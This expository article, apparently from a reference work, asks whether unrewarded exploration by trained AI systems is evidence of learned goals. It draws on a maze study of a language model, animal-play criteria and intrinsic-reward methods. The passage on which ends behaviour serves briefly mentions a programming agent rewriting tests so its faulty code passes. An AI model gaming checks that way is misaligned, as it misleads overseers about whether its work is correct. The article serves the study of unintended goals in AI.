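# Unrewarded exploration as evidence of goals in trained AI systems

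## What would count as a goal, and what as behaviour that serves none?

Unrewarded exploration is wandering, tinkering or extra effort by a trained AI system that neither its assigned task nor the scoring in its training calls for. It interests safety researchers because it might be a sign that training has left the system with a goal nobody intended. It might also mean very little, because systems that learn from examples and from trial and error pick up all kinds of habits, many of them with mundane causes.

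It can be hard to tell whether a behaviour serves a goal. In a small experiment reported in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, move through mazes drawn as text, one step at a time, to a marked square. In one kind of maze, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it did so in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 of 100 runs, and 75% of the moves that strayed from a shortest path went towards the key. Training may have given the model a goal of collecting keys, or the model may be repeating a pattern from texts about games, where keys usually matter. To choose between these explanations, we need a definition of a goal and a list of the alternatives, and both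 depend on how people train such systems.

### Training and use

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. An agent, meaning the program that acts, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the training reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. In modern systems a neural network computes the policy, and the network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected total reward,

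$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\,],$$

where $r_1$ is the reward at the first step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many methods do this in a simple loop. They run the policy, check which actions came before more reward than usual, and nudge the weights so that those actions become more probable in similar situations.

When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights and put the system to use. The system can then act without reward, so "it does this because it gets rewarded" is strictly a statement about its past. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a network, and that the finished agent need not care about reward. It also predicts that such agents will not come to value reward primarily. A later post, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities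 researchers)*, narrows this to the claim that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximise the reward function. Even this weaker claim means that we cannot infer a system's goals from its reward function alone.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning researchers use "goal" both for maximising total reward and for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. The discussion below concerns only the concrete kind.

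The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how language models go through more stages. In pre-training, developers train a network on enormous amounts of data, and for text the network learns to predict what comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on a chosen dataset, for instance of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, with rewards that depend on human preferences or, in areas like mathematics and programming, on whether an answer is correct. To turn the model into an agent, developers add software that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps.

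A language model differs from a maze agent trained from scratch in two ways. Before it receives any reward, it can already reproduce patterns from human writing, including stories about people who hunt for keys. It also usually gets its task from a prompt at the time of use, so the task may be one it was never scored on in training.

### What a learned goal predicts

Here, a learned goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour flexibly tends towards across varied situations, as a result of training. Flexibility is mainly what distinguishes a goal from a simple tendency. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way they stay pressed against it, whereas a dog that sees food through a fence goes round. Crediting a system with a goal means predicting that, like the dog, it will find another route when the usual one is blocked, change its path when the target moves, and still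 tend to end up in the same place when it starts somewhere unfamiliar.

The philosopher Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, defines minimal goal-directedness as aiming for a state in many kinds of situation and maintaining it despite disturbances. By his standard, bacteria and chess programs have goals, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state it keeps seeking. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly ties agency to behaviour that adapts robustly across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals.

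Dung also describes a more demanding kind, which he takes from animal psychology. A system under habitual control repeats actions it has learned tend to work in a given situation. Under goal-directed control, it represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, and uses both to work out what to do. To tell the two apart, psychologists teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant to it. The rat should press less straight away if its behaviour is goal-directed, but keep pressing for a while if it is habitual.

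Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out of the definition, so a system could have a learned goal in this sense without feeling anything. This is partly because consciousness is so hard to investigate that including it would make any verdict about agency just as contestable.

The maze experiment illustrates the required flexibility. Arghal and colleagues rotated the grids, mirrored them, and swapped the start with the target, and found no statistically significant change in how well the model navigated. This is what we would expect if the model was pursuing the marked square, whereas a memorised sequence of turns would have failed. The prompt supplied this goal, so the result shows what flexible pursuit looks like but leaves open whether training gave the model goals of its own. Missing a target counts against a goal only if the system was able to reach it. In the same experiment, the share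 of best moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids, but the model could have been worse at finding the way on the larger grids without having less of a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one reflects how well an observer's model fits the system. Their best argument is that one can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and past behaviour will usually fit both versions. For example, a mouse that heads for some cheese might have the goal of eating that piece, eating any cheese, or no longer being hungry, and it might or might not go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Dung disagrees, arguing that the patterns are objective features of behaviour, even if an observer has to think in terms of goals to notice them.

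The argument about detail seems right that goals can be identified only so precisely, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop trying to identify them. An experimenter who swaps the cheese for a cracker can rule out one description of the goal, but must leave the remaining ones open. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept such measures as useful tools, provided that researchers are open about the assumptions. So a claim that a system has a goal should be no more specific than the tests support.

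### Non-instrumental relative to what?

Behaviour is instrumental when it serves some further end, and non-instrumental otherwise. A rough check is whether the same policy would reach the end just as often without the act. If it would, the act did not serve that end. The answer depends on which end is meant, and a trained system has at least three candidates: the assigned task, the training reward, and any goals of its own.

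Suppose an agent's task is to reach the exit in mazes. In training, it received 1 point for reaching the exit within a generous time limit and nothing for anything else. On the way, it regularly turns into a side corridor where a lamp stands, then walks on to the exit. The detour does not help with the task, and the agent would earn the same reward without it, so it is non-instrumental relative to both the task and the training reward. But if training has somehow given the agent a goal of reaching the lamp, the detour is instrumental to that goal.

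An agent can also gain reward without doing its task. For example, a programming agent may gain reward by rewriting the tests so that its faulty code passes them.

Calling a behaviour "non-instrumental" is uninformative without saying which ends it fails to serve. An observer who establishes that a detour serves neither the task nor the reward has ruled out two ends. The detour may still serve a goal of the system's own, serve nothing, or be its own end, as in animal play, for which biologists have worked out criteria. With commercial language models, even ruling out task and reward can be difficult, because outsiders rarely know in detail what the training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this lack of public information among its main evidence gaps.

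### Five explanations for the same detour

When a system does something that its task and reward do not seem to call for, there are five explanations to consider.

- Hidden usefulness for reward: the act pays after all, in a way that the observer missed. The lamp might light up a junction, so that the agent gets lost less often.
- A training by-product, meaning a habit that training left behind although it serves neither the reward nor a goal. Early on, the agent may have stumbled on the exit by way of the side corridor. The detour cost nothing, so nothing in training removed it.
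- Imitation of the training text or the prompt. This is what Arghal and colleagues suspect in the case of the key: the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and the instructions in the prompt do not always suppress the association. They offer it as a conjecture.
- Random noise. Many systems pick actions partly by chance, and the language model in the maze did too.
- A learned goal, which makes the lamp or the key something that the system's behaviour flexibly tends towards.

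Noise is often the easiest explanation to rule out, because random errors have no consistent direction. But the 75% figure for the key is weaker evidence against noise than it seems. Every step on an open grid leads either nearer to the key or further away, so a good share of random wrong moves would approach it anyway. Another maze in the same study provides stronger evidence. It had two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A model indifferent between the routes would have done so about half the time. The model's paths also changed considerably when the researchers ran the identical maze without the key, which noise alone is unlikely to explain.

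The other explanations can overlap. A habit may begin as useful behaviour and persist after it stops being useful, and a system could acquire a goal by imitating people who have it. Knowing where a behaviour came from is therefore not enough to tell whether it now serves a goal. That requires situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour.

### The lamp, with numbers

Suppose that only two explanations of the lamp detour are left. Either the agent has a learned goal of reaching the lamp, or it has a fixed-route habit of turning into that particular corridor. Suppose also, for illustration, that the detour has a probability of 0.8 under each explanation when the lamp is in its usual place. The likelihood ratio measures how much seeing the detour favours the goal over the habit. It is the probability of the detour if the agent has the goal, divided by its probability if the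 agent has the habit. Here the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so the detour is no evidence either way, however many times the agent repeats it with the lamp in that place.

Now the observer moves the lamp to another part of the maze. An agent with the goal should still go to it, again with probability 0.8. An agent with the habit will mostly walk into the old corridor and pass the lamp's new position perhaps one time in ten.

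| Observation | Probability if goal | Probability if habit | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour to lamp, usual place | 0.8 | 0.8 | neither |
| Detour to lamp, new place | 0.8 | 0.1 | goal, 8 to 1 |
| No detour to lamp, new place | 0.2 | 0.9 | habit, 4.5 to 1 |

Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, so two detours to a moved lamp favour the goal by 64 to 1. What to believe afterwards also depends on the starting point:

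$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

If someone initially gives the goal a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, one such detour raises the odds to 8 to 9, just under even. A second raises them to 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) builds a formal score on a ratio of this kind, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes its score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one.

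Independence matters because a second detour adds almost no evidence to the first if the lamp's new position lies on another route the agent habitually takes. The agent would pass the lamp there anyway. The observer should put the lamp somewhere different for each trial.

The 64 to 1 ratio also compares only the two explanations used to calculate it. If the lamp is useful because it lights up its surroundings, the agent may well visit it in its new place too. Moving the lamp would then not separate that explanation from a goal, though lighting the whole maze might. The agent could also have a crude reflex to step towards whatever is bright, which would lead it to the moved lamp just as a goal would. A wall across the direct path would separate these two explanations. An agent with only the reflex should get stuck at the wall, like the filings behind the card, while an agent with the goal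 should walk away from the light for a few steps to get round.

Behaviour is evidence for one explanation over another only where the two predict different things. Rajcic and Søgaard give the limiting case of a maze with no cheese, where random wandering is indistinguishable from the pursuit of cheese.

The useless key is roughly like the lamp before anyone moved it. An association from games and a goal of collecting keys both predict that the model will drift towards the key. Arghal and colleagues observe that the key distracts the model even in runs where the model never collects it, which fits a passing association slightly better than a goal. A maze with the key behind a wall, where the model had to move away from the key first to fetch it, would distinguish the two explanations more clearly.

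## How do biologists decide that an animal is playing?

Biologists face much the same problem with animals. An otter that tosses a pebble between its paws gets no food from it, and nobody can ask the otter why it does this. For a long time observers relied on resemblance to human play. In *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, the comparative psychologist Gordon Burghardt (2010) points out that we think a dog is playing because it acts, and seems to feel, as we do when we play.

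Biologists can't reliably tell whether a turtle or an insect is playing by whether its behavior looks like play. Young cockroaches grapple with each other in what looks like a fight but lacks the usual outcomes of one, and biologists have declined to call it play. Pellis and Pellis observe in *Play Behavior* that almost everyone would call the same behavior play in two kittens.

### Five criteria

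Burghardt proposed five criteria to reduce the guesswork, and he explains them in detail in his book *The Genesis of Animal Play*. A behaviour counts as play only if it meets all five, each in at least one respect.

1. It is not fully functional where it occurs: some part of it does nothing for the animal's current survival. This excludes foraging, courtship and escape.
2. It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself. This excludes tricks that an animal performs only because food follows.
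3. It differs from the serious version of the behaviour in form or timing. It may be incomplete, exaggerated, clumsy or early for the animal's age, or have an unusual target. This excludes serious behaviour that simply fails, such as a real pounce that misses.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid form. This excludes one-off accidents as well as tics.
5. It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and free from serious stress or strong competing urges. This excludes what animals do because they are in distress.

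The pacing of caged animals shows why one criterion isn't enough. A bear that paces its cage gains nothing by it and does it repeatedly without prompting, so it could pass a loose test for play. But it takes the same number of steps each time and puts its feet in the same places, and bears tend to pace in poor living conditions.

Burghardt leaves pleasure out of his short summary of the criteria because it is hard to establish in a turtle or a fish. An observer can therefore apply the criteria without first determining what the animal feels, so they might also be usable on software.

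### Bumblebees and balls

*Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022) applied all five criteria to an insect. The idea came from an earlier experiment in which bees learned to roll balls for a reward. Between sessions, some balls lay in the tunnel to the food, and the bees often rolled them for no apparent benefit, although they had enough room to walk past.

For their first experiment, the researchers connected a nest to an arena. A clear path led to a feeding area with as much sugar solution and pollen as the bees wanted. Nine small wooden balls on one side of the path could roll, and nine on the other side were stuck to the floor. The researchers watched 45 tagged bees for three hours a day over 18 days. To leave out accidental bumps, they counted a roll only if the bee approached the ball head-on, climbed onto it and turned it for at least 0.4 seconds.

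The 45 bees rolled balls 910 times in total, between 1 and 117 times each. Of these bees, 37 rolled balls on at least one more day after they had found the food.

Before their first roll, the bees entered the two ball areas about equally often, with 118 entries to the movable balls and 99 to the fixed ones (P = 0.63, where P is the probability of a difference at least this large if bees have no preference). After their first roll, they entered the area with movable balls 1,467 times and the area with fixed balls 952 times (P < 0.001). The balls in both areas had the same size and colours, so the preference probably came from what happened when a bee climbed on one.

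The researchers then went through the serious purposes that rolling might have served.

If the bees had been looking for food, they should have probed the balls with their tongues or bitten them, but none did. The timing didn't fit a search for food either, because among females, which forage for the colony, rolling peaked early in life and then declined while foraging kept rising. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) add in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* that bees give up on a flower without nectar after a few tries, whereas they rolled balls more over time. Chittka also worked on the bee study.

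Bees clear dead nestmates and debris from their nests, but these balls lay well outside the nest, beside a path that was already clear. The bees also rolled them in all directions, sometimes towards the path, and often kept rolling after they had reached the outer wall. The earlier experiment had shown that bees can steer a ball to a particular place, so the varied directions were not due to a lack of skill.

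Mating could have explained the behaviour only in males. The males touched movable balls 528 times, rolling them in 330 of those cases, but never exposed their genitals, which males do when mating. The researchers saw 16 mating attempts during the experiment, all with female bees.

This is good evidence because each rival explanation predicted something observable that didn't happen. But it rules out only the purposes that somebody thought of. It also leaves open a delayed benefit, such as practice for handling flowers, though the criteria for play allow for one.

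### Testing whether an activity is its own reward

An animal might keep returning to a ball only because seeing it triggers a response. Place-preference testing avoids this problem. The experimenter repeatedly pairs an activity with a particular place, then removes the activity and checks whether the animal still goes there. Other researchers had already used this method to show that young rats find social play rewarding.

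Galpayage Dona and colleagues tested 42 female bees. For four hours a day over two days, the bees had to pass through a coloured chamber to reach food, and the researchers switched the chamber between blue and yellow every 20 minutes. Half the bees always found balls in the yellow chamber and nothing in the blue one, and the other half found the reverse. Each bee then chose once between the two chambers, which were now both empty and had baffles at the entrances so that the bee couldn't see inside.

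The bees tended to choose the colour in which they had rolled balls (P = 0.026). They also had a clear general bias towards yellow, but that can't explain the difference between the two groups by itself, since both would have had it. Still, one choice each from 42 bees is a small amount of data.

The comparison chamber was also empty, so the bees may have preferred a chamber with objects in it, whether or not the objects rolled. *Object learning* (Huetteroth, 2025) makes this more plausible by discussing a study in which fruit flies acquired a preference for balls that do not move. The first bee experiment is partial evidence against this explanation, because the fixed balls there attracted fewer visits. Neither experiment shows how much a bee would give up to roll a ball, a kind of question that researchers have since put to language models.

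### Does play rule out a goal?

Bees get faster at handling flowers with practice. Galpayage Dona and colleagues reasoned that if rolling balls served a purpose, the bees should have become faster at that too. The bees didn't improve, and if anything they slowed down, though the trend was not statistically significant (r = −0.39 over 22 data points, P = 0.06). The researchers took this as a sign that rolling was play rather than goal-directed behavior.

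The bees didn't roll the balls faster over time, but this seems to count against little except the aim of getting the ball somewhere as soon as possible. Speed is a good measure of progress when there is something to finish. A bee that empties flowers faster brings home more nectar, but rolling a ball has no set end, and a bee that "wants" the ball to keep turning under it has no reason to hurry. People who walk for pleasure don't get faster every week either. The scattered tracks are better evidence that the bees weren't taking the balls anywhere, because bees can steer.

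The criteria therefore describe activity that is rewarding in itself, as distinct from the pursuit of an end state. A dog that walks round a fence to reach food is trying to get a result and stops when it has eaten, but a dog chasing its tail may be enjoying the chase, with no result that would count as success.

An agent could have a strong learned goal and never do anything that a biologist would call play, which matters if we want to use these criteria as signs of a learned goal. If the maze agent that detours to the lamp has a goal of reaching it, the agent will probably walk there by a short route, just as it walks to the exit. Nothing about that walk is exaggerated, incomplete or clumsy, so the detour fails the test of form.

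The opposite error is also possible, because an activity could pass for play without much of a goal behind it. Each moment of the activity might trigger the next, so that the agent continues for a long time whenever it happens to start, but would never look for the activity if someone moved it.

An animal that is playing can still have goals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science loosely defines play as the willing pursuit of seemingly unnecessary costs for the sake of "idiosyncratic ends". Its example is an eight-year-old chasing a pretend monster round the kitchen. The child will cut corners and change direction to catch the monster, so the pursuit is flexible even though catching it is worth nothing.

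An activity can also be the goal of other behaviour, and some of what the bees did looks like this. They left a clear path to reach the movable balls, and they chose a chamber by its colour. Yellow was on the left for half of them and on the right for the other half, so a habit of turning one way could not explain the choice, though a simple attraction to a colour could. To show that rolling was a goal, researchers would have to block the usual way in, move the balls, or make rolling unpleasant and see whether the bees stopped coming, as psychologists do with rats and levers.

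So the criteria help show that a behaviour is not a means to one of the obvious ends, but we need a separate test to tell whether it is aimed at anything.

### Telling play from exploration

Exploration can look like play, since both involve handling things for no immediate gain. The psychologist Corinne Hutt separated the two in her 1966 paper *Exploration and Play in Children*, and they differ mainly in timing. A child explores an unfamiliar object to find out what it does, and explores it less as it becomes familiar. Play comes later, when the child knows the object and tries out what she can do with it, and it increases for a while.

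The bees' rolling fits Hutt's pattern for play. It rose over several days, peaked when the bees were about three to seven days old, and then declined. But in the first experiment the bees were growing older and getting used to the balls at the same time. Perhaps a bee of any age would roll balls for a few days after first encountering them.

Galpayage Dona and colleagues spent ten days giving balls to two groups of bees, 13 that were at most three days old and 33 that were at least ten days old. Eleven of the young bees rolled balls, compared with 14 of the older ones, and the young bees averaged 11 rolls each while the older bees averaged 4 (P = 0.02). The two groups should have behaved alike if novelty alone drove the rolling. Age affected how much the bees rolled balls, as it affects play in many mammals.

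Age and sex differences alone are weak evidence of play, though. In *Sexual dimorphism and the impact of aging on ball rolling-associated locomotor behavior*, researchers attached fruit flies to microscope slides and gave them a light ball to turn with their legs. The sexes differed here too, but the study treats the movement as a kind of locomotion.

Hutt's distinction can't replace a check for hidden usefulness, which matters for trained systems. An increase in the activity over time counts against mere curiosity about a new object, but the activity would also increase if an animal were slowly learning that it brings some benefit.

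### Otters, flies and hidden benefits

*The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* (Allison, Reed and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard that check can be. The study covered 50 captive otters of two species at three British sites. Asian small-clawed otters pull their food out of shells and crevices, while smooth-coated otters mainly eat fish. If juggling were practice for extracting food, the small-clawed otters should juggle more, and those that juggle most should be the best at extracting food.

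The researchers hid minced meat in medicine bottles with screw tops, tennis balls with slits, and stacks of toy bricks. Frequent jugglers spent more time with these puzzles, but they were no more likely to solve them and no faster when they did. The two species did not differ significantly in how much they juggled, although only six of the otters were smooth-coated.

Allison and colleagues reasonably call it premature to reject the practice explanation for juggling. Many of the old otters had arthritis, which could have hidden any gain in dexterity, and the puzzles were strange man-made objects. The study also only compared otters that juggled a lot with otters that juggled less. A more direct test would be to stop some otters from juggling and see what they lose, but such deprivation studies raise practical and ethical problems. Similar studies have not always found that play matters. The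 Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites one in which kittens raised without toys hunted as successfully as kittens raised with them.

Hunger may also explain the juggling. In the researchers' regular observations, the median otter juggled 4.5 times when it had not eaten for two hours or more, and once when it had eaten recently. A hungry otter may be handling the nearest pebble as if it were food, which Allison and colleagues call misdirected foraging. This resembles a training by-product in an AI system. But footage from a motion-triggered camera in one group's den showed no effect of hunger. Adults juggled in 17 of 383 clips (4.4%) when hungry and 8 of 173 (4.6%) when full.

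Burghardt seems right, in *Defining and Recognizing Play* (2011), that some play may be a leftover with no benefit and some may be essential for development, and that only research on the particular case can show which. Calling juggling "play" therefore does not show whether it benefits the animal.

For one behavior in fruit flies, it was hard to think of even a plausible benefit. In *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster* (2025), Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth gave flies access to a small spinning carousel. Riding it gives a fly no practice with objects or companions, and little exercise. Some flies avoided it, while others came back repeatedly for long rides. The researchers propose that being moved by an outside force helps a fly calibrate its sense of its own body, an idea they say experimenters can now test.

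The behaviour counted as voluntary only if the flies got onto the carousel by choice. According to Leipzig University (2025), the glass dome left too little room for them to fly onto it, and the researchers could distinguish flies that walked on from flies that landed there in an uncoordinated jump. Accidental visits were rare among the flies that seemed to be playing. Northumbria University reports that the researchers needed about seven years' worth of film from several carousels because they had to wait for the flies to act of their own accord.

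The differences between individual flies may be the most useful finding for people who study AI systems. An average over all the flies would have mixed enthusiasts with avoiders and could have shown almost nothing. Networks trained with the same recipe from different random starting points may differ in a similar way, so it makes sense to examine each one before averaging.

### Objections to the criteria

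Pellis and Pellis regard the criteria as a good starting point but find two of them hard to apply. The first is that play must not be fully functional, but adult animals sometimes gain immediate benefits from play, and it is unclear how small the benefit must be for the behaviour to still count as play. The second is that play must begin in a relaxed state, but while severe stress suppresses play, mild stress can encourage it.

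Burghardt allows for the second problem by accepting that boredom and a lack of company may promote play. This improves his definition but makes it a weaker test. Galpayage Dona and colleagues admit that their bees may have rolled balls because a laboratory offers so little else to do, and the criteria don't determine whether that would make the rolling less playful. Pellis and Pellis reply that detailed knowledge of a species can settle how much stress is too much. That is reasonable for rats, which scientists have studied for decades, but less reassuring for an animal that nobody has studied.

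The criteria may also be too broad. Burghardt himself says they cover gourmet cooking, doodling and infants learning to walk. He sees this breadth as an advantage because it allows comparisons across very different species, but it also means we can predict little from the label. Pellis and Pellis report that animals that do a lot of one type of play are not more likely to do a lot of another, and that the types seem to have evolved separately. If a trained system met all five criteria in one activity, we would have no reason to expect it to play in other activities.

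In an article hosted by Faunalytics (2015), the behavioural biologist Edwin van Leeuwen says that intuition has some value when we watch close relatives such as chimpanzees, but that more distant species call for stricter criteria. Language models call for the stricter criteria too, because their ability to sound more like us than any chimpanzee does comes from training on human writing rather than shared ancestry.

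Meeting the criteria doesn't prove that an animal enjoys what it is doing. Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that rolling balls feels good to bees. Chittka and colleagues think this kind of evidence raises the probability that insects have feelings, but they also give a reason for caution. Many animals stop trying to get away after receiving shocks they can't escape, which looks like despair, but experimenters have produced the same effect in headless cockroaches.

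### The criteria as tests on trained systems

Each criterion suggests an experiment on a trained system, though some of them survive the move better than others.

| Criterion | Test on a trained system | Result that counts against play | How well it translates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fully functional | Block the behaviour and measure training reward on the kinds of task used in training | Reward falls | Well, if the testers know the reward; otherwise badly |
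| Rewarding in itself | Pair the activity with one of two similar rooms, then offer both rooms empty | No preference for the paired room | Only if the system has memory |
| Different in form | Compare the actions with those the system uses when the same act earns reward | The same efficient sequence | Fairly for simulated bodies, poorly for text |
| Repeated but not rigid | Start many runs from different situations, with random choice of actions switched off | It happens once, or as one fixed sequence everywhere | Well |
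| Begun when relaxed | Vary the workload, time limit and penalties | It appears mainly when the system is stuck or in unfamiliar surroundings | Badly |

Biologists judge whether a behaviour is "functional" by asking whether it helps an animal survive. A trained policy is shaped by reward instead, so the equivalent question is whether the behaviour raised reward in the situations that training contained. A detour that is useless in the current maze may have raised reward in an earlier one. In one respect software is easier to study than animals, because researchers can copy a system, prevent the copy from making the detour and measure how much reward it loses. They can also repeat the training without the lamp. Outsiders who don't know what a commercial model was rewarded for have to guess whether a behaviour was functional, much as biologists do.

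Judging function by training reward instead of survival also affects what "rewarding in itself" can mean. An animal can find a behaviour rewarding without it helping survival, because evolution favours survival while the animal's brain has its own reward system. An ordinary trained policy has only the training reward, so rolling a ball was functional if it earned some of that reward and was never rewarding in this sense if it earned none. A policy's behaviour can be rewarding without being functional only if we define "rewarding" by what the system chooses and will make an effort to reach.

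Place-preference testing does define it that way, but the bees had to learn which colour went with the balls. A policy with frozen weights and no memory can't learn this. Hutt's distinction can't be applied to such a policy either, because nothing ever becomes familiar to it. Both tests are possible within a single run for an agent that remembers earlier steps, or for a language model that can refer back to earlier text.

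Rigidity is easier to check, but random choice of actions can make a fixed habit look varied. If researchers switch off the randomness, any remaining variation must come from the situation. This would help to expose habits like those of pigeons that repeat a ritual because food once happened to follow it.

"Relaxed" has no clear counterpart in a trained system, because a policy does not get hungry or tired or face predators. The nearest equivalent is probably having no competing demands, as when the task is finished and plenty of steps remain. But with a language model, an experimenter mostly creates that situation by describing it in the prompt, and a model told that it has a free afternoon may just write what people write about free afternoons. It may be better to drop the word and keep the criterion's purpose, which for biologists is to exclude behaviour caused by distress. The closest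 equivalent in a trained system is behaviour caused by breakdown, such as going round in circles because no learned response fits. If an agent tinkers most when its task is impossible or its surroundings are unlike anything in training, breakdown is a better guess than play.

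## Why would an agent explore when exploring earns it nothing now?

Suppose a maze agent keeps looking into side rooms while the exit is in plain view. Every detour delays its reward, and a malfunction is a poor explanation because the agent isn't stuck. It might have a goal of its own, but two more ordinary explanations need checking. Its designers may have added a reward for exploring, or exploring may have helped it earn more task reward later.

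### Paying an agent to explore

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. An agent that gets a point only for leaving a large maze may wander at random for a very long time before it earns one, and until then training has nothing to reinforce. Designers therefore often pay the agent for exploring as well. *What You Think is What You See* (2026), which trains agents that combine vision and language, uses the standard formula:

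$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} + \beta \times \text{intrinsic reward}.$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much intrinsic reward counts relative to task reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a side room earns an intrinsic reward of 3, training will favour the detour as long as it reduces task reward by less than 0.3. "Intrinsic" means only that designers calculate this reward from what the agent experiences or learns, whatever the task is. Four versions of intrinsic reward are common, and they predict different behaviour.

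**Prediction error** rewards the agent for being surprised. A second network, the world model, predicts what the agent will see next, and the reward is larger the further the prediction is from what happens. The agent should seek out whatever the world model gets wrong and move on as the predictions improve. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues put such an agent in a simulated room with one or two objects and no task. It first learned to predict the effects of its own movements, then turned its attention to the objects, and eventually gathered them together. They call this play, but it would fail the biologists' first criterion if we judge function by training reward, because the agent was trained to produce surprise.

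**Information gain** rewards an agent for how much an observation adds to what it knows. A simple version gives the agent a total of $\log(1+N)$ for trying an action $N$ times in the same situation. The first try adds 0.69 and the tenth about 0.10, so the agent should try everything a few times, including actions that do nothing.

**Learning progress** rewards an agent for how much its prediction error falls. The agent should therefore spend its time on things it is currently learning and avoid those it has mastered or can't learn. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that learning progress is an abstract target that researchers can only approximate, for instance by tracking how the error changes in one region.

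**Empowerment** is the reward for being in control. It measures how much the agent's choice of action $a$ determines the next state $s'$:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s'),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other, and $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing each action. At a junction where four moves reliably lead to four different squares, empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. At the bottom of a pit where every move leaves the agent in place, it is zero. An empowerment-seeking agent should collect tools and avoid traps, and familiarity doesn't reduce what it earns.

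### The noisy television

A television showing random images can help tell these rewards apart. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues put a television in front of a curiosity-driven agent and let it switch channels. Agents learned far more slowly with the television there, though some still learned to earn the task reward.

In a grid world from *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half of the 900 cells always look the same, and each of the others shows 200 pixels that are randomly black or white on every visit. A world model's best prediction for a random pixel is halfway between black and white, which is always wrong by 0.5. Its error for the whole image is therefore about $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5^2} \approx 7.07$, however long it trains. An agent rewarded for prediction error can get about 7 on every visit to the random half, while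 its reward from the other half shrinks. An agent rewarded for learning progress soon gets nothing from the random half, because the error stops falling. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding learning progress for this reason.

A second screen, on which each button always brings up its own picture, would separate the rewards further.

| Agent paid for | Screen of random images | Screen with one fixed picture per button |
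|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Stays indefinitely | Leaves once it can predict the pictures |
| Information gain, by counting | Stays if every image counts as new; otherwise leaves | Leaves after a few tries of each button |
| Learning progress | Leaves soon | Stays while it is learning, then leaves |
| Empowerment | Ignores it | Keeps returning, if few other places offer as much control |

These predictions apply to an agent that is still learning. When developers freeze a policy, they usually stop calculating intrinsic reward, and the agent keeps doing whatever used to earn it. A frozen agent that never met a television in training might walk past one, even if prediction error shaped the rest of its behaviour. So staying to watch random images is some evidence of a reward for surprise, but ignoring them is weak evidence against one.

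Researchers who control the training can directly change an agent's incentive to explore. In *What You Think is What You See*, that incentive came from prediction error, which vanished early in training. A step called rejuvenation made the error jump again, and the agent went back to states it already knew. A learned goal such as reaching a particular room would give it no reason to revisit them.

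### Children, adults and agents in the same game

People also explore without a task or a score, so we can ask which of these rewards resembles human curiosity. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools and try to stay alive. The analysis included 26 children aged at least eight and 24 adults, who played for up to 20 minutes. A video explained the buttons but gave no objective, and the game showed no score.

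The researchers trained three kinds of agent, with 13 training seeds each. Two kinds were curious agents. They rewarded one for reaching the edge of unfamiliar territory, an approximation of information gain, and the other for entropy, the variety of states it visited. They rewarded the third for staying healthy and unlocking achievements, such as making a tool. Adults explored better than both kinds of curious agent on every measure, and the agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach similar performance. The agents rewarded for achievements beat the curious ones on most measures, but they were rewarded for nearly the same things those measures counted.

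Lidayan and colleagues then calculated how much entropy, information gain and empowerment each player had achieved. Players with more entropy and empowerment also explored more successfully, but information gain was not linked to success. The researchers suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions have no effect.

Measures of entropy and empowerment aren't enough to show that people seek variety and control. The agents rewarded for entropy ended up with less of it than the other trained agents. The agents rewarded for achievements had about as much entropy and empowerment as those rewarded for novelty, although they weren't rewarded for either. Inferring the agents' rewards from these measures would have given the wrong answer in both cases. We should be equally cautious about inferring goals from them in a system whose training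 we don't know.

A smaller result suggests that exploration without an assigned task can still involve goals. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who voiced goals more often, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements per episode (a correlation of 0.8). The analysis was exploratory and the sample was very small, and engaged children may talk more about what they are doing.

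### Exploring because it pays later

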